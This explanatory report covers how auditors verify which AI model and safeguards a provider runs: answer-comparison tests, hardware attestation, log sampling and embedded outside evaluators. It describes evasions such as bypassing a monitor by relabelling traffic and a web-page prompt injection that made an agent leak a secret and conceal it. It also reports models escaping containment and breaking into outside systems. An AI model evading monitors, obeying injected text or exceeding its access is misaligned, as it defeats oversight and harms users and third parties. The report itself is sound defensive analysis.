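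The researchers simulated services that sent between none and all of their requests to an altered model. The figures below are the test's average chance of catching the alteration across all these shares:

| Alteration | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90% |
| Strong compression (4-bit) | 39% to 64% |
| Mild compression (8-bit) | 5% to 13% |

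The first row matters most for safeguards because it shows that the test can detect when somebody has told a model to drop its restrictions. The test also detected early signs of training on harmful answers. It mostly missed mild compression, which probably changes the model's behavior less.

Zhu and colleagues found a false alarm when they tried several tests on commercial services. The equality test flagged one provider's version of the model Mistral every time because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. The researchers' version of the test compared answers character by character, so the missing space put every character in the wrong position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time. The rank test had not raised the same false alarm.

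### Honest services that give different answers

Providers can legitimately run the same model in many ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may discourage repetition or add standing instructions. A test that compares the service with the trusted copy run in only one configuration can wrongly flag these choices as a substitution.

A change of settings usually shifts all of a model's answers together, while a substitute model that answers only some queries adds a few odd ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test a service. It measures how improbable each answer is under the declared model, adjusts for temperature to remove the shared shift, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. The service fails if it gives more of these than the trusted copy does under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

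The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that the researchers considered honest. They then replaced some of the answers with answers from other models. When they replaced 10%, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. The older equality and rank tests, adjusted to allow for the same legitimate configurations, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the researchers' comparison.

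The table shows the chance of detection when a provider claims to run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and the auditor sends 200 requests the way an ordinary user would.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
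| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model. The test presumably caught one and not the other because the two companies ran the model differently, so the test partly detects the settings. Doubling the number of requests did not help with the last row. If the developer had improved the safety training between the two releases, an auditor would want to know about this substitution, and the test would almost always miss it.

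A single audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. At that price, frequent checks are affordable, but the auditor needs the model's weights, so the method doesn't work when developers keep the weights private.

Agents complicate the comparison further because they choose tools and carry out long tasks, and a provider may change their instructions often. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore compares which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs. Its test told apart all 630 pairs of models tested. When honest providers added their own instructions, it raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the equality test and 53% for the rank test.

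Later results were less favorable. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried six existing tests, including those based on tool choices and random numbers, on an honest service for coding agents in nine legitimate configurations. Every test raised false alarms in at least one configuration. When the model's step-by-step reasoning was turned off, the equality, rank and random-number tests flagged the service every time.

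When Lu and colleagues compared the service only with its default configuration, the rate of false alarms rose from 24% with one batch of tasks to 37% with four. More data made it easier to detect differences that were real but were not caused by a substituted model.

A wider margin of error does not solve the problem. Some honest configurations differed more from the default than altered versions of the model did, including a version that no longer refused harmful requests. A margin wide enough to accept every honest configuration would also have accepted that version.

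The researchers instead make the list of permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. They combine several kinds of evidence and check whether any single configuration on the list explains all of it. In their experiments, this test kept false alarms within the limit they had set and, on average, ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time.

This means that if Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, declares only "model X", its declaration is too vague to test. The firm should list the settings and instructions it may use, and the auditor should review the list before accepting it. If a permitted configuration allows weaker safeguards, Larkmoor can use them and still pass the test.

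### When the provider may know the questions

Comparing answers can reveal accidental changes, but Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that it cannot prove a model's identity when the provider has tuned its system to the auditor's questions. They suggest publishing some of the questions so others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If only the answers to the secret questions change, the provider may have tuned its system to the public ones.

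In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an audit that hides which questions count. They cite Meta's preparation for searches by Japanese regulators. The audit tests the fairness of classifiers, AI systems that sort cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The auditor compares how often the system approves people from two groups.

Suppose an ordinary audit asks about 400 people, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. To catch this, the auditor can include control questions to which it already knows the system's real answers, for example from the company's public service. The chance that at least one control question exposes the deception is:

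1 − (1 − *q* × *m* / *n*)^*k*

Here *m* is the number of answers the company alters, *n* the total number of questions, *k* the number of control questions, and *q* the probability that the company fails to recognize a control question. If 50 of the 400 questions are controls and the company recognizes none of them (*q* = 1), the auditor detects the tampering 22% of the time when the company alters two answers, 72% when it alters ten, and over 99% when it alters 40. If the company recognizes half of the controls (*q* = 0.5), the chance of detecting two altered answers falls to 12%.

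In the new version, the auditor and the company agree on a larger set of questions, say 2,000. The company answers them all and gives the auditor a hash of the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then looks up 400 answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. The company has to alter answers throughout the 2,000 to hide a gap.

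The larger set helps because the company can't be sure how large a gap a random sample will show. The gap may be larger than in the full set, so a cautious company has to alter a larger share of the answers to be reasonably sure of passing. The set's size alone doesn't make deception easier to catch, because *n* in the formula becomes 2,000, and ten altered answers out of 2,000 are the same share as two out of 400.

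The researchers applied the formula to real datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness. For race in a dataset of American criminal defendants, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 control questions. For a dataset of social media posts in which the smallest group made up only 8% of the total, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The 90% figure is based on the company erasing the whole gap to be safe, but a company willing to risk failing the audit could alter fewer answers.

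Larkmoor's payment monitor is also a classifier, since it either holds a payment or lets it through. An auditor could use this method to check the monitor's decisions on 2,000 payment orders. But Larkmoor would know that all 2,000 belonged to an audit, and could run them through a working monitor while real payments bypassed it. The control questions should therefore be orders that customers have already sent, so the auditor can compare the monitor's decisions in the audit with what happened to the payments.

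### Drawing tasks at random from a complete log

The auditor can also examine work the agents have already done. Suppose Larkmoor sends 1% of its tasks to an undeclared model. If the auditor draws 300 tasks at random from a complete log, the chance that at least one of them went to that model is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The number of tasks in the log hardly affects this result, provided it is much larger than 300. The undeclared model's share of those tasks matters far more. If the model handles only 0.1% of them, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same probability.

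There is a theoretical argument for drawing the tasks at random. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a company that may switch models after an audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing the questions works better than random sampling. Their proof concerns fairness tests of yes-or-no classifiers, so it supports random sampling at Larkmoor only by analogy.

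Larkmoor should hand over the log, or a hash of it, before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise Larkmoor could correct the entries for the 300 chosen tasks and leave the rest unchanged.

The auditor also has to recognize the undeclared model's tasks, which will make up only about three of the 300 sampled. The text alone is unlikely to reveal so few. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, a service failed only if more than five to eight of its 200 answers were odd, depending on the setting. The auditor therefore needs a record of which model handled each task. If that record identifies only half of the undeclared model's tasks, the chance of finding one drops from 95% to 78%, and the auditor has to sample about 600 tasks to get back to 95%.

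If Larkmoor rents its model, the supplier may have such a record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting AI systems that escape human control, explains that the supplier logs an agent's calls to the model, while the company's own systems log what the agent does with its tools. But some suppliers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. An auditor who plans to use the supplier's records should have Larkmoor agree in advance to leave the logging on.

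The 95% means little if Larkmoor is the only source of the log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of agents' inputs, tool use and outcomes. Such logs would help show that nobody changed an entry later, but not that every task was logged. The auditor still needs the bank's record of payments to find unlogged tasks, such as those of Larkmoor's 40 undeclared machines.

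### What the auditor needs, and what a match leaves open

An outsider can easily get a trusted copy if the developer has published the model's weights. For a private model, an outsider checking a reseller can use the developer's official service as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this with nine OpenAI models and told all of them apart. But an outsider checking the developer itself has no independent copy. An auditor who tested the model before its release can keep the answers and ask the same questions again later, though the developer will already have seen the questions.

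Someone inside the company can check which model is running without inferring it from the model's answers. Gomez and colleagues recommend that internal auditors at AI companies use cryptographic checks to verify that the model version in use is the one that passed the safety tests.

A provider can also help outsiders verify which model it runs. In the *IMMACULATE* (2026) scheme, the provider publishes a hash of the declared model and temporarily saves some of the numbers computed for each answer. The auditor sends random requests that look like an ordinary user's and uses cryptographic methods to check how the answers were computed. Alternatively, the hardware running the model can provide proof of which model it is.

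All the query tests require a way to send questions and see the answers. A bank can do this with a public chatbot, but Larkmoor's agents read invoices and send payments inside the firm's own systems. The auditor needs permission to give tasks to every group of agents, because testing the ones that serve customers would not show which model runs the accounting department.

Even a perfect match with model X would not show that safeguard Y is on, because Y is a separate model and X's answers are the same with or without it. A safeguard inside the model can also be hard to check, because it may affect only a few unusual requests. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can edit a prediction model to change one decision while leaving the other checked decisions the same, and that queries alone do not reveal the edit. To find out whether Y is working, the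 auditor has to send orders that Y should hold through every route that real payments take.

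## What does hardware attestation prove about a running AI system?

An auditor who compares a model's answers with those of a trusted copy can only infer which model is running. Some processors can report directly which software a machine has loaded, in a signed statement called an attestation. The processor produces the attestation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's owner can switch a program off but can't read its memory or alter it while it runs.

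If Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, used attestation, the bank and the insurer would have to trust the chip's maker instead of Larkmoor's logs and staff.

### One attestation, step by step

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed an attestation procedure for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. Adapted to Larkmoor's payment agents, it works like this:

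1. The auditor approves a configuration and computes hashes of its parts: model X's weights, the standing instructions, monitor Y and its threshold, and the software that runs them. The auditor signs this list of hashes and publishes it.
2. Larkmoor starts a machine, which loads the files in a trusted execution environment. The processor computes the hashes of what it has loaded.
3. The verifier, who may be the auditor, the bank or anyone else, sends the machine a fresh random number.
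4. The processor signs the random number together with the hashes. It uses a key that the manufacturer has certified and that Larkmoor can't read.
5. The verifier checks that the manufacturer has certified the key, that the random number is the one just sent, and that the hashes match the approved list.
6. The program creates a new key inside the protected area, and the attestation vouches for that key. The program then signs its answers with it for the rest of the session.

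Each step blocks a different trick:

| What Larkmoor might try | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Load a cheaper model or an edited monitor | The hashes differ from the approved list |
| Send last month's genuine report again | The report contains the wrong random number |
| Write a false report | The certified key did not sign it |
| Let one clean machine answer for all the others | Answers from the other machines lack the session's signature |
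| Change an answer after it leaves the machine | The signature no longer fits the answer |

Without the session key, Larkmoor could keep one compliant machine to answer every challenge while the other 199 did the real work. The key exists only on the machine that passed the check. If a payment order has no signature from such a key, the bank can tell that it did not come from an attested session.

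The hashes cover only what the auditor chose to include. If the monitor reads its threshold from a database while running, Larkmoor could raise the threshold without changing any hash. The auditor therefore has to find out which settings the program can read after it starts, and either add them to the list or make the program refuse changes.

For everything on the list, attestation provides the automatic trigger that was missing when Boeing strengthened its flight-control software. A changed file no longer matches, whether or not the firm thinks the change is important. But harmless updates also break the match, so the auditor has to approve each one before Larkmoor installs it.

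Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the inspected organization maintains the list, since it could add the hash of the cheaper model. The design calls for an independent keeper, such as a regulator, and a public log that reveals any later change. Bicakci published the design without building it, so evidence on cost and reliability has to come from other systems.

### Proof that a named safeguard ran

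Ordinary attestation shows what software a device has installed, but not what the device then computes, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI*. Their system for small devices, such as cameras that classify images, also proves that a particular program ran to completion and produced a particular result. The proof added only 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each run.

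In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for the safeguards of AI agents. Someone who chats with an agent online can't see whether the safeguard its developer advertises is switched on, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's instructions.

The researchers put the safeguard inside a wrapper, an open-source program that all of the agent's inputs and answers must pass through. The processor hashes the wrapper and the safeguard before the developer loads the private agent. For each answer, the processor signs the wrapper's hash along with a hash of the question and the answer. Anyone can compute the wrapper's hash from the public code and compare it with the signed one, while the agent's instructions stay secret.

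They tried this on Amazon's servers with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on messaging services. They then attacked their own system by changing a line of the safeguard's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the answer shown to the user 100 times. Verification caught all 210 attempts.

The protection slowed the agent down. In one experiment, the safeguard was a model that looks for harmful content. In the other, it was a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

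| | In the protected environment | On an ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 30% |
| Writing the answer | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38% |
| Fact check | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 28% |
| Writing the answer | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. A delay of about a second on an invoice would hardly matter to Larkmoor.

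The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $1,680 a year if run continuously, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about $91 a year, for the small one that the agent would otherwise need. The protected environment requires a larger machine because it has to hold the entire operating system and all the supporting software in memory. A firm that already rents large machines would probably face a much smaller increase.

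The system's signature covers the question and the answer but no random number from the user, so the checks that Jin and colleagues describe would also accept an old proof if the old question and answer came with it. This matters little to someone who has just asked a new question, but a bank that wants to know whether the safeguard is on today should send its own random number.

The other limitation is that the models ran elsewhere. The agent used GPT-5.1 and the harmful-content check used Llama Guard 3, both through an outside service. The proof shows that the wrapper sent the text out for a verdict, but not which weights produced it. If the outside service had secretly switched to a cheaper model, as some unofficial resellers do, the proof would still have been valid.

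### Checking the weights before the model starts

A firm can close that gap by running the model inside the protected environment too. In November 2026, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B this way on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026).

The attestation covers the machine's software and startup commands. That software contains the expected hashes of the model's files. At startup, a loading program checks the downloaded weights and configuration against these hashes and lets the model start only if they match. The software also checks that the graphics chip is genuine and in its protected mode.

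The user therefore has to check only one report, and the attested software checks everything else. Larkmoor couldn't get around this by deleting the comparison from the loading program, because that would change the program's hash.

The system's main purpose is to show users where their data goes. Agents often have to send information to outside services, for example to search the web. Before anything leaves the machine, the system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. If it gets no confirmation that the entry was logged, it doesn't send the data.

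This ordering is meant to keep actions from being left out of the log, which can happen with ordinary tamper-evident logs. In the researchers' tests, all 13,402 requests that reached outside tools matched a log entry. At Larkmoor, every payment order from such a machine would be logged before it reached the bank.

The log runs in a separate protected environment and numbers each user's entries, so a missing one leaves a gap in the numbering. A provider might also keep two logs and show users the more flattering one. To prevent this, each machine reports which log it writes to, and users can check that they are reading the same one.

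Recording everything added little time. Over 723 tasks averaging about 18.5 tool calls each, it raised the mean time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Both versions ran in the protected environment, so this figure excludes the overhead of the protection itself. The slowdowns of 25% to 38% in the experiments by Jin and colleagues include that overhead, but their agent depended on outside services, so neither result measures the full overhead of running a large model this way.

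A matching hash also doesn't show what a program does. Shiina and colleagues assume that users read the code themselves or rely on someone who has. Attestation can save the auditor from checking the same program on 200 machines, but somebody still has to examine it once.

### What cloud providers and AI companies offered in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined four large providers' offerings, based on their documentation as of May 22, 2026. Customers could already rent the components. Google had virtual machines with protected memory and a service that verifies attestations, Amazon had the protected environments that Jin and colleagues used, and NVIDIA had added protected modes to its H100 and B200 chips.

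The providers' ready-made AI services did not give customers this protection. A firm that sent questions to a model through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock got no attestation of which model had answered. Ansari found no documentation of a protected service from OpenAI or Anthropic.

This may be changing. Shiina and colleagues say efforts are under way at both companies, citing a September 2026 announcement by OpenAI and research Anthropic published in 2025. They also cite a Microsoft service that Ansari's survey did not cover. Bicakci says the service has a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the standing instructions.

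Anthropic and Google also sign parts of their models' reasoning so they can recognize it when a customer sends it back. These signatures give an auditor weaker evidence than attestation does, because the provider is vouching for its own output.

Ansari estimates that attestation of a running model is two to three years from general use, and blames providers' product decisions more than missing technology. Ansari puts certificates that link each answer to the exact weights and input at roughly five to ten years away. These ratings are largely one author's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, gave the same rating for five, and differed by one point on the other two.

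Larkmoor's ability to prove which models it uses today therefore depends on where they run. If it runs monitor Y itself, it can rent protected machines and attest to Y. If it rents model X from a supplier that offers no attestation, it can prove which supplier's address its agents contacted, but it still needs the supplier's records or statistical tests to identify the model.

### Whether the approved safeguard works

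When Jin and colleagues tested their safeguards, the harmful-content check caught only 54% of the unsafe text, and 41% of its alarms were false. The fact checker caught 81% of the false claims. The attestation would be equally valid whether the safeguard judged an answer correctly or not.

A dishonest developer could make the results worse. The safeguard must be open-source so that users can compute its hash, which means the developer can also study a copy in private. A Larkmoor engineer could try thousands of wordings for a suspicious payment order until one got past the monitor, then use it on the attested system. For these reasons, the researchers warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety.

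Keeping the safeguard secret would not solve the problem if Larkmoor wrote it. The auditor could instead have an outside supplier provide an encrypted monitor that only the protected environment can open. Larkmoor could still learn something from the monitor's verdicts, but each attempt to do so would leave a trace if the system logged every verdict.

The monitor still needs testing with payment orders that it ought to hold, but attestation makes the results useful for longer. Suppose the monitor holds 48 of 50 suspicious orders in January. In June, the bank can check whether Larkmoor still uses the same monitor by comparing its hashes with January's, which it couldn't know without attestation. If they match, the January result may still be out of date because criminals have found new tricks, but not because Larkmoor quietly changed the software.

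### Instructions that arrive after the check

The approved hashes describe files, but a language model also responds to text it reads later. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the danger on their own protected system, using invented data. A user told the agent a secret, asked it not to share the secret with outside services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent sent the secret and gave the user only the opening hours.

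This required no tampering with the model or the software, so attestation could not have prevented it. The log recorded the request, including the secret, so the user could discover the leak afterward.

Someone could attack Larkmoor's agents in the same way, with an invoice that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the supplier as already approved. Bicakci's design includes a cleaning step because applicants might hide self-serving instructions in their research proposals. Before the model receives a document, software removes invisible text and records anything suspicious. It also stores hashes of the original and cleaned versions, so an auditor can check what it removed. Bicakci still expects some hidden instructions to get through.

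The instructions could also come from Larkmoor. In the system Jin and colleagues built, the hash leaves out the developer's agent to keep it private. If that agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it might disable the safeguard there. The researchers suggest letting developers load only text prompts, which can't run as programs.

But a text prompt may be enough to get orders past a monitor. A manager could tell the agents to describe certain customers' orders as routine, and a monitor that relies on those descriptions would let the orders through. The auditor can prevent this by including the standing instructions in the approved hashes and by giving the monitor the original invoice instead of the agent's summary.

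### Machines that never send a report

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. Larkmoor's 200 declared machines could all pass the check every minute while its 40 undeclared machines paid invoices without a monitor. Enron similarly moved debts into entities that it left off its balance sheet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks. An inspector has to check that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and follow the rules, that the known chips do no undeclared work, and that no large groups of chips are hidden elsewhere. The paper is about treaties between states, and computing that occupies thousands of chips for months. Larkmoor is far smaller, but its auditor faces the same questions.

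An auditor can account for the use of known machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, which would issue a signed receipt for every job and certify when the chip was idle. The receipts and idle certificates for a data center would have to add up to its full capacity.

Larkmoor's 200 machines provide 4,800 machine-hours a day. Suppose the receipts for one day show 3,900 hours of attested payment work and 612 idle hours. The other 288 hours are missing, equal to 12 machines running all day. If the auditor didn't know the total, Larkmoor could discard any receipts it wanted to hide, and the auditor would not notice.

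The total depends on Larkmoor's own list of machines, so the auditor needs an independent inventory. Petrie and colleagues suggest monitoring the factories that make powerful AI chips and registering every chip in a database. Baker and colleagues would track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. If the database shows that Larkmoor bought 240 chips and the auditor can find only 200, Larkmoor must account for the other 40.

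No such register exists for the chips that companies already own, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these would be difficult to trace. They also suggest exempting users of small numbers of chips, which could include a firm of Larkmoor's size. Until a register exists, the auditor would have to compile an inventory from chip sellers' invoices, cloud providers' bills and records of electricity use.

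Baker and colleagues do not want inspectors to rely on the chips alone. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features built into the chips, including attestation
- devices that read a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, backed by rerunning random pieces of the declared work
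- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

A power sensor might reveal that a data center uses more electricity than its declared work requires. But such measurements are imprecise, and the authors think they suit cases where a small share of undeclared work does little harm. At Larkmoor, a small share could do a lot of harm, because the firm could process its most dubious payments on unmonitored machines.

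Larkmoor's bank could reject any payment order that lacks a signature from an attested session, which would be simpler than counting chips. The 40 undeclared machines could then no longer make payments directly. They could still send orders through a declared machine, but the monitor there would check those orders first.

For this to work, the attested program has to send the payment itself. Petrie and colleagues point out that protected hardware has limited information about where its inputs come from and what happens to its outputs. If another program at Larkmoor could also pay invoices, the firm could have the attested monitor check every order, file the proof, and then pay whatever the result.

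A bank can control payments because every payment passes through it. The work of agents that write software or answer customers has no such checkpoint where the bank could control it, so the auditor needs the inventory for those agents.

Petrie and colleagues also describe encrypting a model's weights so that only approved chips can use them. This would keep model X off Larkmoor's undeclared machines, but the firm could run a different model there.

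### When the firm can open the machine

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of these protections. This matters more if Larkmoor owns its machines than if it rents them, because a firm that keeps machines on its own premises can work on them for months unobserved. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to run its servers properly, which is reasonable as long as Amazon has nothing to gain from helping its customers cheat.

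The proposed defenses fall into two groups, the first of which makes tampering visible or self-defeating. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed enclosures that show if they have been opened, cameras in data centers and regular inspections of a random sample of machines. Petrie and colleagues would put each chip in an enclosure that erases the chip's signing key if anyone tries to break in. They would also have experts take apart a sample of components to check that the manufacturer built what its design documents describe.

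Inspecting samples works well against widespread tampering. Suppose Larkmoor has opened 20 of its 200 machines. An inspector who examines 27 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. To have the same chance, the inspector has to examine 90 machines if the firm has opened only five, and 190 if it has opened one.

Larkmoor may need to compromise only one chip. If its engineers extract that chip's signing key, ordinary machines could use the key to sign false reports. The accounting of receipts would help expose this, because if one chip's receipts show 20 machines' worth of work, other machines are obviously using its key. The verifier could then stop accepting that key.

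The other group of replies moves the checking off the AI chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough to convince a rival state, partly because designers put speed first. Hardware flaws are usually impossible to fix after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices could be simpler, and engineers could attach some to existing chips. Baker and colleagues consider the necessary research unfinished.

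How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Ansari judges none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an organization with the resources of a major state. A payments firm that wants to save money on computing has far fewer resources, and it would have to spend part of the savings on breaking into its own hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Anyone can check it without seeing the model's weights or trusting the chip. Opening the machine would not help Larkmoor, because the proof doesn't depend on a secret key in the hardware.

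Researchers have produced such proofs for small models. For the most capable ones, Ansari estimates that the extra time and computing required are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable, and expects practical use to be another five to ten years away. Bicakci also considers the overhead prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Suppose proving a verdict took 1,000 times as long as reaching it. A monitor that takes half a second to judge a payment order would then need more than eight minutes to prove each verdict, far too long for a firm that sends 100,000 payments a day. But the auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of verdicts, like the sample of tasks from Larkmoor's log. Proving 300 verdicts would take about 42 hours of computing.

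## How much can outside evaluators see inside AI companies?

A hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can identify the model behind an answer, but outsiders need access to the company itself to learn how many agents it runs for its own work, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether anyone reads the monitor's warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators roughly the access that their own employees have. Anthropic let a team in that October. In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements that critics regard as a retreat.

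### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table gives the details of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Mainly one AI system, through the interface that customers' software uses, plus a few internal documents |
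| 2, moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | One or more systems with their safeguards removed, samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff in several departments |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and buildings and staff at short notice |

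The levels differ most in how well they cope with a company that lies:

| Level | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, "shadow" systems, sophisticated fraud |
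| 3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties, tampered hardware |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 2, auditors compare statistical signatures of the model they examined and the model the company has deployed to check that they are the same. But they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The check should catch an engineer who updates a model and forgets to tell the auditors, but it offers little protection against a company that recognizes the auditors' questions.

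Unannounced inspections and hardware attestation appear only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. In the meantime, they recommended level 1 for all developers of highly capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Surprise checks could start sooner. An auditor with level 2 access could repeat the model comparison at random times for very little money, and might catch a company that restores the approved model only for scheduled checks.

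### Why evaluators wanted to work on site

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by a group that tests whether AI models deceive people, gives three reasons why this is too little:

- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.
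- Many risks depend as much on the controls and habits around a model as on the model itself.
- A model may recognize the evaluation.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. They evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during internal tests. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

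METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried working on site. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor covered only traffic that another program had labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting altered the label and let an agent's work bypass the monitor. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, unmonitored.

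METR called the labeling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The flaw had a similar effect to Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, leaving 40 machines off its list, though Anthropic had not hidden anything.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, though they had planned only two. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, so they depended on what OpenAI gave them. The first set of transcripts was too limited, and they had to ask for a fuller one. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

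### The September pledges and the conditions outsiders set

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

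The AI Evaluator Forum publishes standards for outside evaluations. It says that, at a minimum, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the company, and that their pay should not depend on what they find.

Charnock and colleagues go further, asking that evaluators see whatever the company's senior safety staff can see and that the company give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the report, but it could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. The evaluators would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend.

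OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles on September 22. In it, the company asks for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but for other findings it could let a company postpone bad news unless the agreement sets a deadline.

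### What the evaluators got

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

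On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in the most detail.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Does it cover the company's internal agents? | Right to publish |
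|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Yes | Yes, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models undermine the controls on them | Yes, as one of four questions | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards | Perhaps, in a second assessment of monitoring | Yes, with redactions |
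| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | No, but it can test at least one internal-only model | Yes, with redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | No | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

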